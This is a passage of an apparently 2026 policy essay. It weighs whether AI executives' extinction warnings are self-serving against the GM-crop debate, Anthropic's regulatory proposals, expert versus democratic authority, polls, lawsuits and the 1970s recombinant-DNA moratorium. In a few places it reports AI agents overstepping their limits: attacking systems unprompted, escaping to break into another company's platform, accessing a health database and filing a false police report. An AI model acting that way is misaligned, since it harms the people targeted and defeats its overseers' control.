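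Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic sets an example of responsible conduct and other companies copy it to attract staff and customers. He says the strategy works better if Anthropic is the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He may well be right, but concern for safety and desire for profit would then often both give Anthropic a reason to stay ahead.

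In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related complaint about Alexander himself. In a later essay, Alexander opposed the idea that worried employees should simply quit and raise the alarm. He wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin argues that this plan and the openly domineering plans of some American entrepreneurs "amount to basically the exact same thing", because the good guys accelerate in both.

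Competition may also select for such beliefs. A founder who thinks AI is too dangerous to build will not build it, and an employee who comes to think so may leave, as Coxon did. The people who remain in charge will tend to be those who think that AI is dangerous and that they should build it anyway, and they could all hold that view sincerely.

Alexander's third reason is that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The response to the warnings lends him some support. AI stocks fell in September as the warnings spread, as Lennard concedes, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". However, this backlash doesn't rule out a scheme, because the executives could not have known in advance how investors or politicians would react. Share prices can also fall over a few days for other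 reasons.

In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The amended filing said that Anthropic had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An investor could read that as a warning or as a boast, because progress too fast to control safely might also be very profitable. The filing is weak evidence of motive, since the law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue when something goes wrong.

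### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard's charge is mainly about the effects of the warnings, and most of Alexander's rebuttal misses it because an honest warning can still distract people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others saw headlines about harms it already causes or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

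The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they can't show how newspapers divide their front pages or how legislatures spend their time. A month of hearings on superintelligence probably leaves less time for hearings on data centres. But Lennard's own examples suggest that the public can worry about both. Opposition to data centres was growing three years after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction.

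Lennard has a stronger case about which harms the executives choose to discuss. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) lists losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Cyberattacks and lost jobs are hardly remote concerns, so Amodei was not warning only about the end of the world. But he left out data centres and the use of AI in war, the harms Lennard accuses the industry of ignoring, and both involve things that AI companies build or sell.

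### The rules that Anthropic asks for

The capture charge is easier to check than the others because Amodei has published what he wants. In the September essay he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

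He proposed three steps. First, each company that builds the most advanced models would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same.

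In November Amodei outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controlling the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

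These proposals would impose costs on Anthropic, but most of them could also help it against its rivals.

| What Amodei proposes | Who would bear the cost | Possible advantage to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | All frontier companies | Anthropic has already started, so its rivals have more to change |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | All frontier companies, especially the one in the lead | American rivals could not use the wait to overtake it |
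| Continued limits on exports to China | Chip makers and Chinese AI companies | Weaker competition from cheap Chinese models |
| A federal law that lets states go further and keeps existing liability | All frontier companies | None that is obvious |

The evidence that Amodei wants to shut out small competitors is weak. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks lawmakers to exempt smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander once estimated that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. If that is roughly right, a newcomer who could afford to train a frontier model could also afford to follow the rules. However, the estimate is of little use for judging the effect of a compulsory wait, which would delay a company.

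The cartel charge is harder to dismiss. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if all the companies slow down together, they avoid those losses and each saves some of the money it would have spent on racing. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

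Anthropic might well welcome such relief. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's report on its 2 November securities filing. But it also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and would struggle to pay for them if a slowdown cut into its growth.

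A sincere safety agreement would look like a cartel from the outside, because it would solve the same problem. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. Sacks advised the companies to simply agree not to build superintelligence, but his advice doesn't address this problem. He also objected to waiving competition law, and without a waiver such an agreement would be risky.

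Sacks's complaint about liability doesn't fit the November proposal well either. He had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. Amodei would still hold companies liable only when they failed to take reasonable care, which is more lenient than the strict liability that the European Union will apply to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

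The most damaging evidence for the capture charge came between the two essays, on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates were furious and that the company said it would revise the bill.

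The leaked bill suggests that Anthropic lets its business interests shape the laws it asks for, but it does not fit Stoller's theory very well. If the executives had engineered a panic to get strict rules that only they could meet, they would probably not have followed it with a weak bill. An ordinary company that wants to avoid burdensome regulation would behave in much the same way, whatever its leaders believe about extinction. Amodei asked for tougher rules in November, but it is impossible to tell how far he did so from conviction and how far because the October draft had embarrassed him.

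Critics who doubt that the rules would work have a better argument than those who think they would crush competitors. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Amodei's November proposal to write the evaluators into law answers part of this objection, but the low salaries would remain a problem.

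Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative National Review, that the November proposals got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called them regulatory capture. Other AI companies were more receptive. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. They took this as a sign that the companies do not trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position", which would also explain the requests.

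### Industry money in GM research

In the GM debate, critics said industry money was behind the assurances that GM crops were safe. Greenpeace USA pointed to the AAAS's alleged ties to Monsanto, and Food & Water Watch made a similar complaint about the National Academies. Two studies tested whether industry ties are associated with favourable results.

Diels, Cunha, Manaia and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, examined 94 published articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. They recorded whether industry had paid for each study, whether any author worked for the industry, and whether the result was favourable to the product. Industry funding alone did not correlate with the result, but favourable results were strongly associated with having an author who worked for the industry.

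In *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016) used a much larger sample of 672 articles on how well insect-resistant crops control pests and how long they keep working before the pests evolve resistance. About 40 percent of the articles had a conflict of interest, and results favourable to the company were 50 percent more common in those articles than in the rest. This difference is relative, so if 40 of every 100 articles without a conflict were favourable, for instance, about 60 of every 100 with one would be.

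Neither study shows that industry ties caused the favourable results. A company may fund research mainly on its most promising products, or choose questions likely to have welcome answers. Guillemaud and colleagues suggested that industry priorities could influence the choice of topic, and that scientists might change the list of authors or funders after seeing the results. They also relied on ties visible in the articles, so they would have missed undeclared consultancies.

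The studies don't show that the favourable results were wrong, either. If a GM food is as safe as its conventional equivalent, honest scientists at companies and universities should all report that it is. The larger study is even less relevant to food safety, because a crop that fails to control caterpillars can still be safe to eat. Both studies are good reasons to look harder at papers from company scientists and to want research that the industry did not pay for.

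No comparable study shows that AI researchers with industry ties issue more warnings. The closest evidence is O'Donovan and colleagues' finding about researchers in firms, which links industry with reassurance, as the GM studies do. Probably few of those researchers work at Anthropic or OpenAI, so the finding is weak evidence about Amodei. But it suggests that industry money is at least as much a reason to suspect people who call AI safe as people who warn about it.

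### What a motive can and cannot show

People used the argument from motive against scientists who said GM crops were safe, and they now use it against scientists who warn about AI. The argument is that the speaker would have said the same thing whatever the truth was. If Anthropic would be just as likely to issue its warnings about a harmless technology, they are not evidence of danger, but they are not evidence of safety either. Similarly, a company's self-serving claim that its maize is safe gives nobody a reason to think the maize is poisonous.

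Stoller and Bode therefore cannot show that the danger is imaginary by pointing to a motive alone, just as Greenpeace needed more than Monsanto's money to show that GM food was harmful. Someone who distrusts every interested party has to rely on the remaining evidence. Much remains for GM food, including data on disease trends in North America and western Europe, which no seed company produced. For AI, a consistent sceptic would set aside Amodei and Altman, and also LeCun, since he runs an AI company. That leaves Hinton, Bengio and a large number of academics, who disagree with one another and are also forecasting.

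Motive matters more when a government decides who should write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf takes a similar position. A legislature can follow that advice without deciding whether Amodei is sincere, because even an honest executive may ask for rules that happen to suit his company.

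## The view that expert agreement cannot by itself make a policy legitimate

If everyone who warns about AI were honest, well informed and free of commercial ties, their agreement would be excellent evidence of danger, but it would not settle who should decide what to do about it. A decision to allow or halt a technology binds millions of people who have never studied it. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge, have argued for decades that experts can settle some of the facts but not which risks a society should accept.

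### Knowledge and the right to decide

A toxicologist who says that a protein in maize is harmless has epistemic authority, a claim to be believed on a question of fact because of what they know. A parliament that votes to allow the maize has democratic legitimacy, a right to decide that comes from the consent or participation of the people its decisions bind. Its members can have that right without knowing any toxicology. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

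People usually make this mistake gradually. An argument for GM maize might run like this:

1. Experts agree that the GM maize on sale is no riskier to eat than ordinary maize.
2. So GM maize is safe enough to eat.
3. So nobody has a good reason to object to it.
4. So governments should allow it.

The experts' agreement supports only the first line. The second adds a rule that a food is safe enough if it is no riskier than what people already eat. Most people would accept that rule, but biologists have no special authority over it. The third line leaves out every objection unrelated to eating the maize, such as resistant weeds or a few companies' control of seed. The fourth adds the assumption that a government must allow whatever nobody has a good reason to oppose. All of these additions may be correct, but someone who says "the science is settled" implies that scientists established them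 too.

Treating factual questions as a matter for the public is the opposite mistake, and it is just as easy to make. Voters can ban a GM maize, but their vote doesn't affect whether it is poisonous.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, showed that officials may get even the facts wrong if they listen only to scientists. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the area. Its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks because they assumed that clay in the soil would trap the caesium. But much of the hill land is acid peat, where plants keep absorbing caesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had also ignored the farmers' knowledge of how sheep graze on open hills. Strictly speaking, his case supports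 consulting more kinds of expert, since the farmers knew relevant facts.

Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) bears more directly on legitimacy. It compares the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany, which all had access to the same science. American regulators mostly asked whether a finished product was dangerous, British regulators paid more attention to the process of altering genes, and Germans argued about the whole programme and the state's part in it. Scientists can answer any of those questions, but a country can't choose between them on scientific knowledge alone.

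Three scholars made a similar complaint in The Conversation after the March for Science, a series of demonstrations in April 2017. They support vaccination and accept that people are changing the climate, but they object to the idea that scientists should speak with one voice. They wrote that for two decades "tunnel vision on food safety" had pushed aside questions about power over the genetic make-up of food, which were central to many people's opposition to GM crops. They also reject the deficit model, the theory that people resist a technology mainly because they don't understand the science.

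### What the WTO panel decided in EC–Biotech

Judges faced this problem in EC–Biotech, the case that the United States, Canada and Argentina brought against the European Communities (as the EU was then called in trade disputes) at the World Trade Organization in 2003. As Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* explains, the complaint covered the general moratorium on new approvals, delays to particular products, and national bans on particular products.

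The main law was the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, or SPS Agreement, which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. It lets each country choose how much protection it wants, even if its neighbours want far less. But Article 5.1 requires a country to base its measures on a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 forbids it to keep a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. A risk assessment for food evaluates the potential for harm to health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms. One for pests and diseases evaluates how likely they are to enter and spread, and what the consequences would be. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows provisional measures, as long as the government keeps looking for more information.

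The WTO panel issued its final report on 29 September 2006, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, a procedural fault. It did not require a separate risk assessment because it saw the moratorium as a decision about how to run the approval system.

The national bans failed for the more basic reason that they "were not based on risk assessments satisfying the definition of the SPS Agreement", according to the ruling as quoted in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). The governments had cited various studies, but none evaluated the risk in the way the agreement required. They also could not rely on the exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed and cleared the products, which did more to defeat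 the bans than any American argument.

The panel said it had not examined whether GM products in general are safe, whether they are "like" their conventional counterparts, or whether the EU may require approval before companies sell them. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a campaign briefing on an interim version of the report, stressed that the complainants had not challenged the EU's biosafety law itself. Countries could still ban particular products if they produced a proper risk assessment.

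The panel told governments that a ban meant to protect health or the environment needs a risk assessment. It did not tell Europeans that they had to accept GM food because scientists thought it was safe. The rule is a sensible guard against invented dangers, but a government whose voters mainly disliked corporate control of seed could gain nothing by saying so, which encouraged it to present their objection as a worry about safety.

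### Refusing a crop for reasons other than safety

Until March 2015, an EU government that wanted to ban an approved GM crop normally had to claim that new evidence had shown a risk. Directive 2015/412 then added Article 26b to EU law, which lets a member state refuse to have a crop grown on its territory for other reasons, including town and country planning, land use, socio-economic effects, agricultural policy and keeping GM material out of other products. A government may also cite public policy, but only together with another reason.

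Under the directive, a government's reasons must not conflict with the EU's assessment of the crop's environmental risks, and its measures must be proportionate and must not discriminate. The government can refuse only cultivation, so shops can still sell imported food made from the same crop. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority remain the authority on the risks, while elected governments decide whether to allow the crop to be grown.

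By October 2015, 17 of the 28 EU member states had asked to keep GM crops out of all or nearly all of their territory, and regions of two others had also asked to keep them out. Under a temporary procedure, they did not have to give a reason, and the bans took effect unless the company that had developed the crop objected.

The EU has since changed its rules for plants from certain new genomic techniques, including gene editing, by adopting Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. These techniques make targeted changes to a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the old GMO rules cover these plants. The regulation divides the plants into two categories.

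| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could occur naturally or come from conventional breeding | All the others that the law covers |
| Approval | Officials check that the plant belongs in the category | Authorisation under GMO rules, with some changes |
| Labels | Only on seeds and other material for growing plants | Required |
| Can a country refuse cultivation? | No | Yes |
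| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Safety explains only part of this table. Lawmakers consider the risks of category 1 plants comparable to those of conventional ones, yet organic farmers may not use them. Plants bred to tolerate a herbicide can't enter category 1. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), such crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", so the objection is to a way of farming. The law also responds to the worry about corporate power. According to IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026), developers of category 1 plants must enter their patents in a public database, though some members of the European Parliament thought this too weak.

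In 2023 the Commission proposed removing the right to refuse category 2 crops, because breeders and farmers need to know what they will be able to grow, but the final law kept that right.

### The cost of overruling a scientific assessment

A legitimate decision can still be a very bad one. The laureates who criticized Greenpeace wrote that vitamin A deficiency caused one to two million preventable deaths a year, and that Golden Rice could prevent many of them. If they were even partly right, opposition from well-off Europeans seriously harmed poor families in other countries, who had no vote in Europe.

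The scholars in The Conversation dispute this. Like Greenpeace, they favour better diets, and they add that the amount of beta-carotene in the rice varies, that cooking may reduce it, and that low yields would put farmers off. These are good questions, but they are factual, so a vote can't answer them, and courts are not well placed to answer them either. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021, but an appeals court there revoked the permit in April 2024, citing conflicting scientific views about its safety.

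Overruling scientists can also lead to arbitrary rules. For decades, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in plants, and EU law exempted the resulting plants from its GMO rules. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that newer methods, including gene editing, were not exempt. Breeders who made one precise change then faced a long and expensive approval process that those who made many random changes avoided. According to the Council's text, laboratories can't always tell an edited plant from a conventional one, so officials had to enforce a distinction they sometimes couldn't detect. The Commission concluded in a study that the law was "not fit for the purpose" of regulating many such plants.

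Rules on gene-edited plants also differ within the United Kingdom. Farmers in England can grow them under a 2023 act. Shops in Scotland and Wales can sell the produce, but farmers there can't grow the plants, and in Northern Ireland nobody can sell the produce at present, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The plants are no more dangerous in Scotland than in England. One could call this self-government or a muddle, depending on whether each government can give a reason for its rules that it would also apply to similar cases.

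These drawbacks are a good argument for requiring governments to state their real reasons and get the facts right, as the 2015 directive mostly does, but they don't show that scientists should make the final decision. The SPS Agreement is stricter because it has the narrower purpose of stopping countries from using health as an excuse to keep out foreign goods.

### Applying the same test to AI

If agreement that GM food was safe did not oblige Europeans to accept it, alarm among AI researchers doesn't by itself oblige anyone to accept a slowdown. An argument for a slowdown can move from expert opinion to policy in the same way as the argument for GM maize: many researchers think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, so the risk is too high, so governments must stop the companies. Whether the risk is too high depends on how much people value what AI might bring them, such as new medicines,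 and how large a risk they would take to get it. Hinton is an authority on neural networks, but he has no special standing to make that choice for everyone else.

Jack Stilgoe, a co-author of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, has long argued for giving the public more say over new technologies, and the survey shows why this might matter for AI. When asked to pick AI's likely harms from a list, AI researchers around the world and members of the British public both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87 percent of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Nine percent of the researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 percent of the public.

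Some of that gap may exist because researchers probably know more about what AI can do, and some probably reflects who expects to gain. A large majority of the researchers themselves worried that AI would harm some people more than others. No science can determine how much disinformation and lost income a translator should accept so that someone else can get a better education.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public and stop speculating about future ones. This goes too far in the other direction. The public may be unconcerned about a danger because nobody has explained it. Their lack of concern does not make the danger less likely, just as a vote among Cumbrian farmers could not have settled how caesium behaves in peat.

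Denmark could refuse to grow GM maize while Spain grew it, and shoppers could avoid labelled GM food, but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe of the kind Bengio fears. If the researchers are right, companies are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and letting them carry on is also a decision that needs public consent. The 2023 pause letter made much the same complaint. The objection that researchers have no mandate to stop AI also applies to Altman, who has no mandate to build superintelligence.

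The exception for insufficient evidence in the WTO's SPS Agreement offers a possible compromise. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could impose a temporary limit based on researchers' warnings if it also funded more research and reviewed the limit when the results came in. The agreement doesn't cover AI catastrophes, so a legislature would have to write the rule.

### What Americans tell pollsters about limits on AI

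Supporters of a slowdown therefore need evidence that the public wants one. In October 2025, the same month it called for a ban on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe.

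The firm also asked about "superhuman AI", which it described as significantly better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In response, 64 percent said that nobody should ever develop it (30 percent) or that developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. But 67 percent expected somebody to develop it.

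The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its questions deserve a close look. Before answering, respondents read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, a summary that seems fair. They also read that many AI researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. Most people had probably never considered that possibility, and it may have alarmed them.

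Respondents also seem to have agreed with almost anything that sounded reasonable. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52 percent also supported unrestricted development. Both approaches therefore had majority support, so some people must have supported both. If other respondents agreed as readily, the large majority for a pause may be less committed than it appears.

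Other evidence suggests that the general demand for rules is real. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which both the public and AI experts wanted more regulation, and the Pew Research Center, which ran it, does not campaign on AI. But a pause is a much bigger demand than more regulation, because it would mean going without new products for an unknown time.

Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the poll's respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. This result is awkward for people who contrast experts with the public. People can legitimately hand a decision to experts, as parliaments do when they set up a drug regulator. The scientists' right to decide would then come from the public, not from their knowledge.

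A poll can't grant that power, though. Respondents spent a few minutes on the subject, risked nothing by answering, and can't be held to their answers. People normally consent through their elected representatives, who have done little so far. Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, but Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that this may change now that the Democrats have won control of it.

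### Official assessments that leave the decision to governments

Governments have set up two international bodies to assess what is known about AI, but neither has the power to dictate policy. The older one grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, drew on more than 100 experts. A team of over 30 wrote it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The writers had full control of the text and made no policy recommendations.

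The team included people who disagree strongly about AI. Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers, and so was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology and doubts predictions of superintelligence. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The National Academies committee on GM crops worked until its members agreed on a text. Bengio's team mostly describes the disagreement without resolving it. For example, the team considers it plausible that AI progress to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the result would be so bad.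 A single probability would have hidden this disagreement, though readers who want a verdict may be frustrated without one.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If governments act too early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Which mistake is worse depends on what people value, so the report is right to leave the choice to governments.

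Even so, they could not avoid every political choice. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, while the previous edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio says the narrower scope lets the report complement the work of other bodies. That is reasonable, but Jasanoff would probably point out that somebody had to decide which harms deserved the attention of 100 experts. Bengio, who chairs the report, has also signed public calls for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or anyone else involved, but this may not reassure a suspicious reader.

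The newer body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and goes to a meeting where governments discuss what to do. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026, so the panel's findings may be ignored in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

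### Company leaders' warnings in court

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for legislatures. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The best known is Public Citizen, a consumer group. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community.

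The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the defendants' own leaders on the dangers of AI, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". It then says, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." This is unusual because plaintiffs normally have to find experts to contradict the defendant. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words against it. If the warnings were advertising, as some critics think, they now expose the companies to legal risk.

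Taken together, the quotations look stronger than they are. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but he was not yet running OpenAI. Amodei didn't say that a bad outcome meant extinction, and according to Swenson he also gave a 3 in 4 chance that things go well. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had only acknowledged "many important concerns". The complaint cites all of these in support of its demand that "Defendants must be stopped", which again treats belief in a risk as support for a policy. Amodei believes in the risk but thinks a complete stop is undesirable.

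The plaintiffs have better evidence in incidents that have already happened. Besides the July 2026 escape at OpenAI, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's platform, the plaintiffs allege in their complaint that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge can examine such incidents in the ordinary way, through witnesses and documents, without deciding how likely extinction is.

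States have also gone to court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October to stop it from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that such systems are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

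The states have a stronger claim to speak for the public than the four advocacy groups do, because voters in most states elect the attorney general. If a judge sided with the groups, the order would have some democratic standing, because it would apply a law that California's legislature passed. But that standing would be limited, because the legislators were writing a law about unfair competition, not deciding whether the world should have superintelligence.

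## How united biologists were about GM technology

Biologists disagreed about genetic engineering, whereas the contrast with AI assumes that the people who understood the technology vouched for it while outsiders objected. In the 1970s, biologists themselves warned about its risks, asked one another to stop work, and then argued in public about whether they had been right to. Decades later, after scientific bodies had judged GM food safe to eat, biologists still disagreed about how GM crops affected farms and wildlife.

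### The alarm of 1974

Some biologists were uneasy about genetic engineering before anyone could do it. In November 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single gene from a bacterium. They issued a warning rather than promoting their achievement, saying that the public needed to know what such methods might one day do to human beings (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

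In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was dismayed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and a strain with cancer genes might infect laboratory workers and spread from them to the public. Berg was indignant but postponed the experiment.

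Berg was learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, a technique later used to create GM crops. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique so much easier that James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, thought it "needed only a child's mind to master". According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists began telephoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the risks at all. That summer, biologists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg.

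Berg and ten colleagues published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to write safety guidelines. They admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile research.

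Watson, Cohen and Boyer signed the call for a moratorium, so scientists who had made the recombinant DNA method easy were asking others not to use it in certain ways. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The pause lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 from the press. The participants disagreed about how large the risks were, but nearly all accepted that most of the research could go ahead if scientists contained the organisms properly. They voted on a draft by show of hands. *The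 Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that Watson, Cohen and another eminent geneticist, Joshua Lederberg, voted against the final document.

The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that their group was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments" and that society should decide that. Sheila Jasanoff and others later made much the same argument about GM crops.

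In the summer of 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched each kind of experiment to a set of precautions. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment relied on weak bacteria. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. For EK2 they had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 they had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The organism would probably die before it hurt anyone, even if a biologist had misjudged the experiment.

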